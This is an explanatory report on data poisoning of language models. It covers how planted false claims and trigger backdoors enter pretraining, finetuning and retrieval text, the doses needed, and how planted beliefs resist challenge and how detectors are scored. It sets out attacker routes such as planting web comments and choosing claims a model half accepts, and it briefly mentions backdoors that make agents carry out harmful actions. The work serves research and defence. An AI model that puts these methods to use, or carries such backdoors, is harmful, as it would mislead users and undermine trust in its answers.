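# Detecting subtly false claims planted in the text that language models learn from

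## How false claims enter the text that models learn from

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It learns to do this, and learns most of the facts it can state, from very large collections of documents. Many products built on language models also fetch documents when a user asks a question. Anyone who can add a document to either source can therefore try to change the model's answers. A *planted claim* is a false statement that someone puts in a document so that a model will repeat it or act on it. A *poisoned document* contains a planted claim or some other planted training signal. Spam and hidden commands are fairly easy to describe, and so to search for. A planted claim in fluent, ordinary prose is much harder to detect because only its content is wrong.

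In *Believe It or Not*, a study of how deeply models absorb false facts, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the atmosphere. The concrete supposedly turns the methane into crystals of calcium methanoate, which seal tiny cracks and make structures stronger over the centuries. Much of this is true, since Roman concrete does mend its own cracks with the help of a gas from the air, but the gas is carbon dioxide. According to *Archeo‐Inspiration from the Cultural History of Glass*, a review of historical materials, water seeps into a crack and dissolves calcium from lumps of lime left in the mix, and the calcium then reacts with carbon dioxide to form carbonates that close the gap. Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, examined concrete from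 a latrine at Hadrian's Villa, outside Rome, and found that calcite, a form of calcium carbonate, had filled pores and fractures and become the main binder.

The false version swaps one gas for another and renames the mineral to match. Slocum and colleagues classify it as "subtle", their category for technical falsehoods that seem plausible until someone inspects them. Unlike most readers, a chemist might object that calcium methanoate (better known as calcium formate) dissolves in water and would make a poor seal.

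### From web page to answer

Training begins with *pretraining*. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make each next token in the text slightly more probable. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this produces grammar, style and factual knowledge together. The procedure treats true and false sentences the same way. After the words "Roman concrete seals its cracks by absorbing atmospheric", each document that continues with "carbon dioxide" makes that continuation more probable, and each document that continues with "methane" makes it less probable.

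Most developers keep their training data private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. Most of the pretraining text came from an initial pool of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team removed pages that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were of extreme length, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality by how closely they resembled sample texts.

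None of these steps tests whether a statement is true. Removing duplicates hinders someone who pastes the same page in a thousand places, but a thousand different wordings of the methane claim would count as separate documents. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) makes the general point that existing filters target spam and toxicity and were not designed to catch a plausible contradiction of an established fact.

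An outsider can get text into the crawl by publishing a site, editing an encyclopaedia or commenting under someone else's article. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach the training text. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then inserted comments into saved pages rather than live sites. Of these comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed filters taken from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Multiplying the three figures suggests that a planted comment would get through on about 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750. The text of advertisements does not appear in the extracted pages at all.

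Graf and colleagues point out that poisoning 0.13% of Common Crawl would affect more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the pretraining dataset for Olmo 3. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in that dataset and Wikipedia 0.067%. The comparison somewhat overstates what an attacker could do, because it assumes an attempt on every page in the archive and counts any page with comments as open, even if a moderator would have deleted the new one. But an attacker may need far fewer documents, since earlier work found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to install a hidden behaviour.

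*Continued pretraining* means further training of a finished model on new raw text. Developers use it to bring a model up to date or adapt it to a field such as medicine. Midtraining is similar but happens earlier, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes it as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". Outsiders can insert text through the same routes as before, but the new corpus is usually far smaller than the original, so a given number of poisoned documents makes up a larger share of it. The word *dose*, meaning the amount of poisoned text, therefore needs care. Some researchers give it as a number of documents, others as a number of tokens or a share of all tokens, and the same dose can look tiny on one scale and large on another.

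*Finetuning* uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, typically example questions with good answers, to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of the model's own answers, often follows. Outsiders have less access to these stages, but they still have some. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that developers may collect material for both stages from large numbers of people. A variant of finetuning called *synthetic document finetuning* matters mainly as a research tool. Researchers have one model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and news items that all present a chosen claim as true, then train another model on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This produces a model with a known false belief, which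 other researchers can then try to find.

Text can also reach a model after training has ended. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question in a collection of documents, and the model writes an answer using both the question and the passages. The model's weights do not change, so a poisoned document in the collection can affect an answer without any training, as long as the search finds it. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records one such case, in which both chatbots repeated a journalist's fabricated blog post.

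### What a semantically clean falsehood is

A *semantically clean falsehood* is a false claim planted in normal, fluent text without a trigger, hidden instruction or odd wording. The nearest term in the research literature comes from Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), which describes false content that enters during training and needs nothing in the later prompt to activate it. NIST's closest category is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour on particular queries.

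Much of the older vocabulary for poisoning attacks fits this problem badly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form of poisoning as a modification, called the trigger, together with a changed training label. Researchers carried this idea over from image classification. The review also found that "stealthiness" means resistance to detection in some papers and a small share of poisoned data in others. An attack described as "stealthy" may therefore contain text that looks abnormal.

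A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned documents and shows only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. In early experiments the trigger was often a meaningless string such as "cf", and the model classified text correctly until that string appeared. Developers can look for such strings in the data, but the methane claim contains no similar string to look for. It is also harder to remove by accident. Graf and colleagues put planted text through the kind of machine rewriting that some developers apply to their corpora. The rewriting removed the signal from the less natural attacks, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to shift a model's beliefs survived.

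A *prompt injection* is an instruction placed where a model will read it, such as a hidden line on a web page telling an assistant to recommend a fraudulent shop. NIST also lists poisoned retrieval collections under this heading, because both attacks require control over a resource that the model reads while answering. The grouping doesn't help with detection, because a page with a false claim about methane and concrete contains no instructions, and a filter that removes instructions from retrieved text would leave it unchanged.

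Honest errors can look identical to planted claims. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) describes how the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" became fixed in AI systems, though nobody meant to deceive anyone. The term may have originated when software read straight across the two columns of a 1959 paper, according to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* reports that the researchers' investigation points to Common Crawl as the likely route into the models.

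Satire is false on purpose, but its author expects readers to recognise that. The journalist Ben Black invented a roundabout count for the Welsh town of Cwmbran as an April Fools' story and labelled it a joke the same afternoon. Five years later, Google's AI overview was presenting the town's supposed world record as fact, according to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*.

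Slanted opinion pushes a preference and need not contain a false statement. An example is text that keeps favouring Boeing over Airbus, one of the brand pairs in Graf and colleagues' training experiments. The line between slanted opinion and false claims is not sharp, since some of their reasons for preferring a brand concerned comfort and others safety, and a statement about safety can be plainly false.

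A planted claim differs from an honest error in its author's purpose, which the text itself doesn't show. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts stated that 183 arsonists had been arrested in New South Wales. Tian and Rizoiu report that, according to police figures, 183 people faced legal action of some kind and 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. Some of those who shared the posts presumably believed them. A detector that flags such a post has found a false claim, but the claim may not have been planted, so test designers have to decide whether to count that as a success.

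Disagreement between documents also does not prove that anyone planted a false claim. An earlier team argued that Roman builders used "hot mixing", a technique that generated high temperatures as the lime reacted with water. Zhu and colleagues found no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing in their sample and prefer to explain similar textures by incomplete burning of the limestone and slow later reactions. Both positions were put forward in good faith in the scientific literature, and the methane claim would look like one more view alongside them.

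### Belief as a number

In the measurable sense, a model's *belief* is a stable preference for one of two competing statements across prompts and tasks. Churina and colleagues score the preference on a single prompt as a difference of log-likelihoods:

belief score = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, given the prompt. Suppose the prompt is a question about which gas helps Roman concrete to heal, and the model gives the true answer, "carbon dioxide", a probability of 0.6 and the false answer, "methane", 0.2. The natural logarithms are about −0.51 and −1.61, so the score is about 1.1. A positive score means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and a negative score means the opposite. If poisoned documents reversed the two probabilities, the score would fall to −1.1.

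The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, here three to one. Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 would also give 1.1, although such a model would hardly ever produce either answer. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to be less probable. Churina and colleagues add up the logarithms over all tokens, while Tian and Rizoiu average them per token in their direct tests, so scores from different papers are not interchangeable. If "carbon dioxide" is two tokens and "methane" is one, averaging changes the 1.1 above to about 1.35.

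A model's preference for a false claim also does little to predict whether the model will act on it. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capital cities. In direct comparisons, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time on average. When a guessing game used the same models' yes-or-no answers, it ended on the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of cases. For this reason, Slocum and colleagues count a claim as a belief only if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

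### Scoring a detector

A detector is any procedure that flags some documents as suspect. Suppose 100 documents in a collection of 1,000 carry the methane claim, and a detector flags 120 documents, 80 of them poisoned. *Recall* is the share of poisoned documents that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, here 80 of 120, or about 67%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless documents that the detector flags, here 40 of 900, or about 4.4%. Precision falls as poisoned documents become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

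Four signals might reveal that the methane claim is false. A *reference check* compares it with a trusted outside source, such as a paper on Roman mortar. *Source reputation* is any evidence, apart from a document's content, of how trustworthy its origin is. A *cross-document check* tests whether the claim agrees with other documents, and the fourth signal is any trace the falsehood leaves inside the trained model. Unlike these signals, a *groundedness check* tests only whether an answer follows from the retrieved documents, so an assistant that fetches the methane page and repeats it accurately will pass. To learn how much harm planted claims do, some researchers train models from scratch on text containing a known amount of false material, which gives them full control but is too expensive to repeat with the largest models. Others give false documents to finished models or place them in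 retrieval collections, and a few record what commercial assistants pick up from the live web, where the amount of false material is unknown. Other experiments measure how well each signal identifies false documents, and probability theory limits what any detector can achieve when such documents are rare.

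## Models trained from scratch on corpora with planted text

The most direct way to measure the effect of planted text is to train two models of the same size, one on a clean corpus and the other on the same corpus with a known amount of planted text mixed in. If the two models differ more than repeated runs of the same training setup do, the planted text is the cause. Most of these models are small because training is expensive. The largest such experiment when it was published, in 2025, planted a trigger but no false claims.

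### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. The team wanted to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when the trigger appears in the prompt and write normally otherwise. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training text and ran every setup three times with different random seeds.

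Larger models also received more clean text. The team followed a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest models trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount to separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size.

Success was a matter of perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens of a text are:

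perplexity = exp(−average of log p over all tokens)

A perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical probability of 1% per token. When perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the text was already visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The smaller share worked as well as the larger one, so the larger models in this range were no more resistant. According to charts published by Anthropic, an AI developer whose researchers took part, perplexity in the two largest models began to climb after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text lay between them. The smallest model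 needed more poisoned documents, and it showed the weakest effect with 250.

In a follow-up, the team tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from a halfway point. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in training, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

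### Why a false fact has more to overcome

A well-chosen trigger phrase occurs only in the planted documents, so the model is trained on only one continuation of it, and another billion tokens of clean text would not add any other. The methane claim is different because other documents about Roman concrete complete the same sentence with "carbon dioxide".

A crude model shows the difference. Suppose that T documents state the true answer, F documents state the false one, and a language model reproduces these frequencies. The false answer then has a probability of F / (T + F), and the belief score introduced earlier is log(T / F). With 10,000 true documents and 250 false ones, the false answer has a probability of 2.4% and the score is 3.7. If the corpus and the number of true documents both double while the number of false ones stays the same, the false answer's probability falls to 1.2%.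 For a trigger, T is zero, so the planted continuation has a probability of 100% however large the corpus is. An obscure fact is closer to the trigger than to the famous fact, because with five true documents and 250 false ones, the false answer has a probability of 98%.

Real models generalise as well as count, so the truth might have some advantage beyond its frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematics problems that each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and to all the wrong solutions that could have been generated. A share of 50% means that the model only reproduces frequencies. When the errors were random, the correct solutions reached 59% in a model with 86 million parameters,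 but smaller models showed no preference for them. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. Most of the gap below 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

A thousand documents that all name methane are much more like the consistent false rule than the random errors, so this evidence suggests that the ordinary training objective would not filter them out. The evidence is limited, since the models were small, the subject was school mathematics, and true and false solutions were equally common. In one exception, a separate corpus where a simple rule corrupted only the first multiplication, the correct solutions got 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

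Other training text can dilute a planted fact even without contradicting it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Many of the biographies described invented people, so nothing else in the corpus contradicted them. But with the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model remembered the inserted material less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents needed to make a model produce gibberish was nearly constant.

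Forgetting probably explains part of the contrast. In smaller runs, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only one part of training. The finished model had no measurable memory of texts that appeared only in the first quarter, while texts confined to the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout. In a larger corpus the copies are further apart, so the model has more time to forget between them. A backdoor also requires much less learning than a biography, since the model only has to link one phrase to one kind of output, and every poisoned document repeats that link.

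Rewording a planted fact can help a model learn it, as well as help the fact get past the removal of duplicates. The larger model trained on varied paraphrases of the biographies supplied personal details from a name alone more accurately than the model trained on exact copies, at least when the number of repetitions was high.

The number of facts also matters. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the training tokens, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Recall rose quickly once the share passed roughly 30%. The team's explanation is that a small model has limited capacity, and using it for general web text reduces prediction errors most unless the biographies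 are common enough. In larger models, recall starts to rise at lower shares.

These thresholds are far above any realistic poisoning dose, but they offer little reassurance, because an attacker planting a single claim does not need the model to store facts about 320,000 people. Gu and colleagues found that a model remembered more biographies when some were discarded and the rest recurred more often. An attacker who repeats one claim concentrates the planted text in the same way.

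### Planted facts and planted preferences

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), reports the earliest of these experiments to plant false statements without a trigger. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Three of their four attacks used triggers. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, covered 50 comparisons between rival products and 50 factual comparisons. The planted answers to the factual comparisons were all false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Europe is larger than Africa. The poisoned documents were short dialogues in which an assistant gave the planted answer, and they made up 0.1% of all training tokens.

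After pretraining, the team turned the models into assistants with two rounds of finetuning, one on example answers and one on pairs of better and worse answers. It then asked them about the same comparisons in new words and checked whether they gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. The poisoned models did so more often than clean ones, for both facts and products. When asked about the areas of Texas and California, the 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas was slightly smaller and gave an exact but false area for each.

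This is direct evidence that planted text can change what a model says about well-documented facts, and that the change can survive finetuning. However, the dose was very large, since a 0.1% share meant 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the team divided them evenly. The planted dialogues also looked much like the test questions, which should make the effect easier to produce and detect.

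In the same work, Zhang and colleagues also tested a much smaller share, 0.001% of tokens, but only for the gibberish attack, because it was the strongest and each additional dose required new models. They did not test whether a false fact survives at this share, a hundredth of the original.

Graf and colleagues varied the amount of planted text, although they studied preferences between brands. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text, using about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text favoured one brand in each of three pairs: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short exchanges, planted 40 of them repeatedly and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the statement favouring the planted brand than to the same statement with the names swapped.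 A model that favoured neither brand would score about 50%.

The table gives the change in this score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size. "Base" means the model after pretraining, and "tuned" means the same model after instruction tuning, the finetuning that turns it into an assistant. The instruction data contained no planted text. The three percentages are shares of all pretraining tokens.

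| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

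At the highest dose, every base model shifted by about 20 points. The largest went from 52.5% to 71.5%, a clear but far from consistent bias. Instruction tuning then removed most of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the largest kept about 14%, or 2.6 of its 19.0 points. In the larger models, the remaining shift is hard to distinguish from noise. At 709 million parameters, for instance, the shift after tuning was 2.7 points at a dose of 0.01% of tokens but only 0.9 points at 0.1%.

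Those figures come from planted dialogues with labelled speakers, which a filter could find easily. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text without labels, the format closest to a semantically clean falsehood. When this text made up 0.1% of tokens, it shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 18.2 points, almost as much as the dialogues did. After instruction tuning, the shift was −0.3 points, effectively zero.

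Some of the drop after instruction tuning may come from a change in the test rather than from the tuning removing what the model learned from planted text. The team tested each base model with questions in the same layout as its planted text but tested the tuned models in their own chat layout, so the questions no longer resembled the planted text. A test that only checks which answer is more probable can also miss a large change. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a small finished model on false capital cities, some facts still passed such a test because the true capital remained more probable. In those cases, though, its average lead over the false one had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 per token on a logarithmic scale.

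Results on brand preferences may not fully carry over to facts. Whether Citroen makes more comfortable cars than Renault is a matter of opinion, and few web pages settle it. The clean models scored between 52% and 56%, close to no preference, so a small shift in probability could change many of their answers. A clean model trained on thousands of accurate pages about a subject starts out favoring the correct answer much more strongly. The same dose of planted text might shift its probabilities as much without changing its answer.

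### Medical misinformation

The lowest reported dose of false factual content is 0.001% of training tokens. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used to train language models, by replacing that share of the tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to propagate medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the open benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical language models. The team also proposed screening a model's answers against a database of medical relationships.

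The dose is a hundredth of the share that Zhang and colleagues used for false comparisons. The two results do not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model preferred a specific planted answer after finetuning, while the other study tested whether its model's output contained more harmful medical content. A rise in medical errors need not mean that any single planted claim has become a stable belief.

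The unchanged benchmark scores matter more for detection. A benchmark can register a planted claim only if one of its questions happens to depend on it, and a few wrong answers disappear in an average over thousands. Measures of overall quality have the same weakness. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a growing share of corrupted tokens and measured their perplexity on clean text. Compared with a clean model, perplexity rose roughly as

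Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are fitted numbers that changed with model size and training time. In the simplest smooth theory a equals 2, so a tenfold smaller share does a hundredfold less damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and explaining them is the main purpose of the work. But under any such law the damage shrinks towards zero with the dose. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than attack studies do because they were measuring general degradation. Fluent false prose should harm general quality even less than corrupted text, because apart from its content it is good training material.

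### From a share to a number of documents

Comparing the doses in these experiments means converting them to the same unit, which takes the size of the corpus and the length of a poisoned document:

number of documents = share × tokens in corpus ÷ tokens per document

Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 billion tokens, 40 for each of its 1.3 billion parameters. A 0.001% share of that is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 of the planted comments, which averaged 37.5 words (roughly 50 tokens). Only 40 different exchanges were available for each brand pair, so each must have appeared around 260 times.

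Souly and colleagues used a similar number of tokens, 420,000, but one-fortieth as many documents, with 250 of about 1,680 tokens each. Someone who runs a website can publish long pages, while someone who posts comments needs thousands of them to remain in the corpus after data cleaning.

The next table applies the conversion to four corpus sizes. The last row uses the upper limit for the pretraining of Olmo 3.

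| Tokens in corpus | 0.001% of tokens | The same dose as 50-token comments | Share taken up by 420,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 120,000 | 2,400 | 0.0035% |
| 52 billion | 520,000 | 10,400 | 0.00081% |
| 260 billion | 2.6 million | 52,000 | 0.00016% |
| 5.9 trillion | 59 million | about 1.2 million | 0.000007% |

If an attack's success depends on the share of the corpus that is planted, an attacker who needs 0.001% of several trillion tokens must place more than a million comments. If it depends instead on the number of planted documents, a few hundred long ones may be enough, though they would make up less than a ten-millionth of the text.

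The brand experiments hint that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the corpus. Larger models trained on more text, so the same share gave them more poisoned tokens. This may be why the shift at 0.001% grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. When the counts were similar, so were the shifts, even though the larger model had a tenth of the share. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens, and their base scores moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as many poisoned tokens, the scores moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

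So for brand preferences, too, the number of poisoned tokens seems to matter more than their share. Still, similar counts did not produce equal shifts. The 150-million-parameter model at 0.01% moved by 16.0 points after 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001% moved by 11.2 after 520,000. Model size also changes in each of these comparisons, and larger models may learn more from each example. The pattern would be expected if brand comparisons have little competing text, and it does not show that a fact supported by thousands of accurate documents would respond the same way.

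Whether attackers could plant a given dose also depends on the make-up of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues argued that a dose of 0.1% of tokens was practical, citing an estimate that attackers could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for an early OLMo model, so by that estimate attackers could have altered a little under 0.3% of the data. Wikipedia contributes only 0.067% of the documents in the dataset for Olmo 3. Its share of tokens may differ, but it could no longer supply anything near 0.1% on its own.

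### The limits of training from scratch

Training from scratch gives researchers full control over the corpus but limits the scale of their experiments. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the text that Olmo 3 used. Zhang and colleagues stopped at about 5% of a full training run, and they finetuned on public datasets that are small by commercial standards. Instruction tuning removed most of the brand preferences, so the strength of later training could matter as much as the amount of planted text. Commercial developers train their assistants for much longer, and it is unclear whether this would erase a planted claim more thoroughly or only change the situations in which it appears.

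The effect of the amount of true text is the other large unknown. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues varied the number of accurate documents on a question while keeping the number of false ones fixed. That experiment would show directly how many planted pages it takes to outweigh a given amount of accurate text, and whether obscure facts are as vulnerable as a simple count of documents implies. Without it, nobody can reliably predict how many copies of the methane claim a commercial model would have to train on before repeating it.

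Much of the newer work on poisoned pretraining studies targets other than factual claims. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), for example, examines whether a planted trigger can make a finished AI agent carry out a harmful action. Experiments with planted facts are scarce partly because they are expensive. Every change to a pretraining corpus requires a complete new round of later training before anyone can see its effect on the assistant, as Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. Researchers who want to plant a specific fact therefore usually start from a finished model. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 synthetic documents per claim with this approach.

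## False documents given to models that are already trained

Researchers who start with a trained model can plant dozens of claims and question every resulting model at length, but the results do not carry over directly to pretraining. The false documents come last and often make up at least half of the new text, which makes the false claims easier to instill, since models in the Hubble experiments remembered late material best. But the model has already trained on the true version, perhaps in thousands of documents, and the new text has to overcome that training.

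### From a false claim to a corpus

Synthetic document finetuning begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. Slocum and colleagues included background, supporting reasoning and likely consequences so that the documents would tell a coherent story instead of repeating one sentence. From the description, a language model generates a list of document types, then ideas for individual documents, and finally full texts, which it revises once. To train the target model on these texts, Slocum and colleagues froze its original weights and adjusted only a small set of added ones, a common way to save computing power.

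Researchers planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The claims fall into four classes by how strongly they conflict with what the model learned earlier.

| Class | Example of a false claim | Earlier training text on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None on the event itself |
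| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts the claim outright |

High scores for events after the cutoff are weaker evidence of finetuning's effect than they seem. The team picked real, newsworthy and surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was that they had not happened. A model with no data on the period tends to treat that version as plausible, and Llama's answers often agreed with it before any finetuning.

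### How many documents it takes

To find how many documents it takes to implant a false belief, Slocum and colleagues trained separate models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. They then asked the models open-ended questions about each claim and used a second language model to judge whether the answers fitted the false account or the true one. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens at about 500 tokens per document. With 10,000 documents, the models answered mostly in line with the false account for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff, while belief in egregious claims continued to grow up to 40,000. The threshold is rough because the team tested no amounts between 2,000 and 10,000.

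How strongly models believe a false claim depends on more than the number of different documents. When the team held the length of training constant and repeated a smaller set of documents more often, belief in the more plausible claims hardly fell, but belief in the egregious ones did. For one egregious claim, the belief rate dropped from 80% to 50% when 2,000 documents, repeated many times, replaced 40,000 different ones. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they applied the claim to related problems much less.

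False claims were easier to plant when the model already found them plausible, which the team could measure in advance. Before finetuning, they gave the original model questions with one true and one false option and recorded the probability it gave the false one. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the planting worked across the 24 claims (r² near 0.6). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 gave a weaker prediction. The exact figure is uncertain with so few claims, but the direction fits how the belief score works, since a smaller initial lead for the true answer takes less false text to reverse. An attacker can therefore have more effect with the same amount of false text by choosing a claim that the model already half accepts.

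The team planted six claims in open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models showed at least as much belief in them as the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which the team could finetune only on synthetic conversations, followed the same pattern, with the strongest effect in the largest model. In the brand experiments on models trained from scratch, the same share of planted text also shifted the larger base models at least as much as the smaller ones.

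### What a planted belief withstands

A false claim would do limited harm if it appeared only in answers to direct questions, so Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks that depended on the claim but didn't ask about it. One planted claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is about 350 °F. The tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The finetuned models consistently relied on the false claim unless it was egregious.

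The team compared this with stating the claim in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), which takes much less compute. They had another model write 20 persuasive versions and used the most effective one. On practical tasks and indirect questions, the prompted models adopted the false claim about as readily as the finetuned ones. A third method, which edits single associations directly in the weights, did badly throughout.

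When the team challenged the models, the finetuned ones were more likely than the prompted ones to keep asserting the planted claims. In one test, an instruction told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. One planted claim was that Kansas voters had passed a constitutional amendment removing protections for abortion in August 2022, when in fact they rejected it. Despite the warning, the finetuned model replied that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model gave the true result. Across the claims, the warning substantially reduced belief in the prompted models but barely reduced it in the finetuned ones. The same happened when another model spent four turns arguing against the claim and pointing out contradictions. The finetuned models often argued back with supporting details from the invented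 world.

The models believed egregious claims less consistently than subtler ones. A model finetuned on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text. A reviewer questioning the model might therefore catch the falsehood with one question and miss it with another, at least for claims that conflict with basic science. For subtler claims, the models usually failed to find the error even when told to look for one.

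Longer reasoning did not help much either. The team planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, and used four methods to make it reason for longer, with instructions to look for contradictions. Its belief in the claims hardly changed up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which it began to repeat itself. It switched sides partway through in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it tended to move towards the truth on egregious claims and away from it on more plausible ones. In the cake example, for instance, the model recalled that 350 °F was common advice, weighed it against 450 °F and settled on the false figure. Recent models can reason productively over far more than 1,200 tokens, so this test does not show what they would do.

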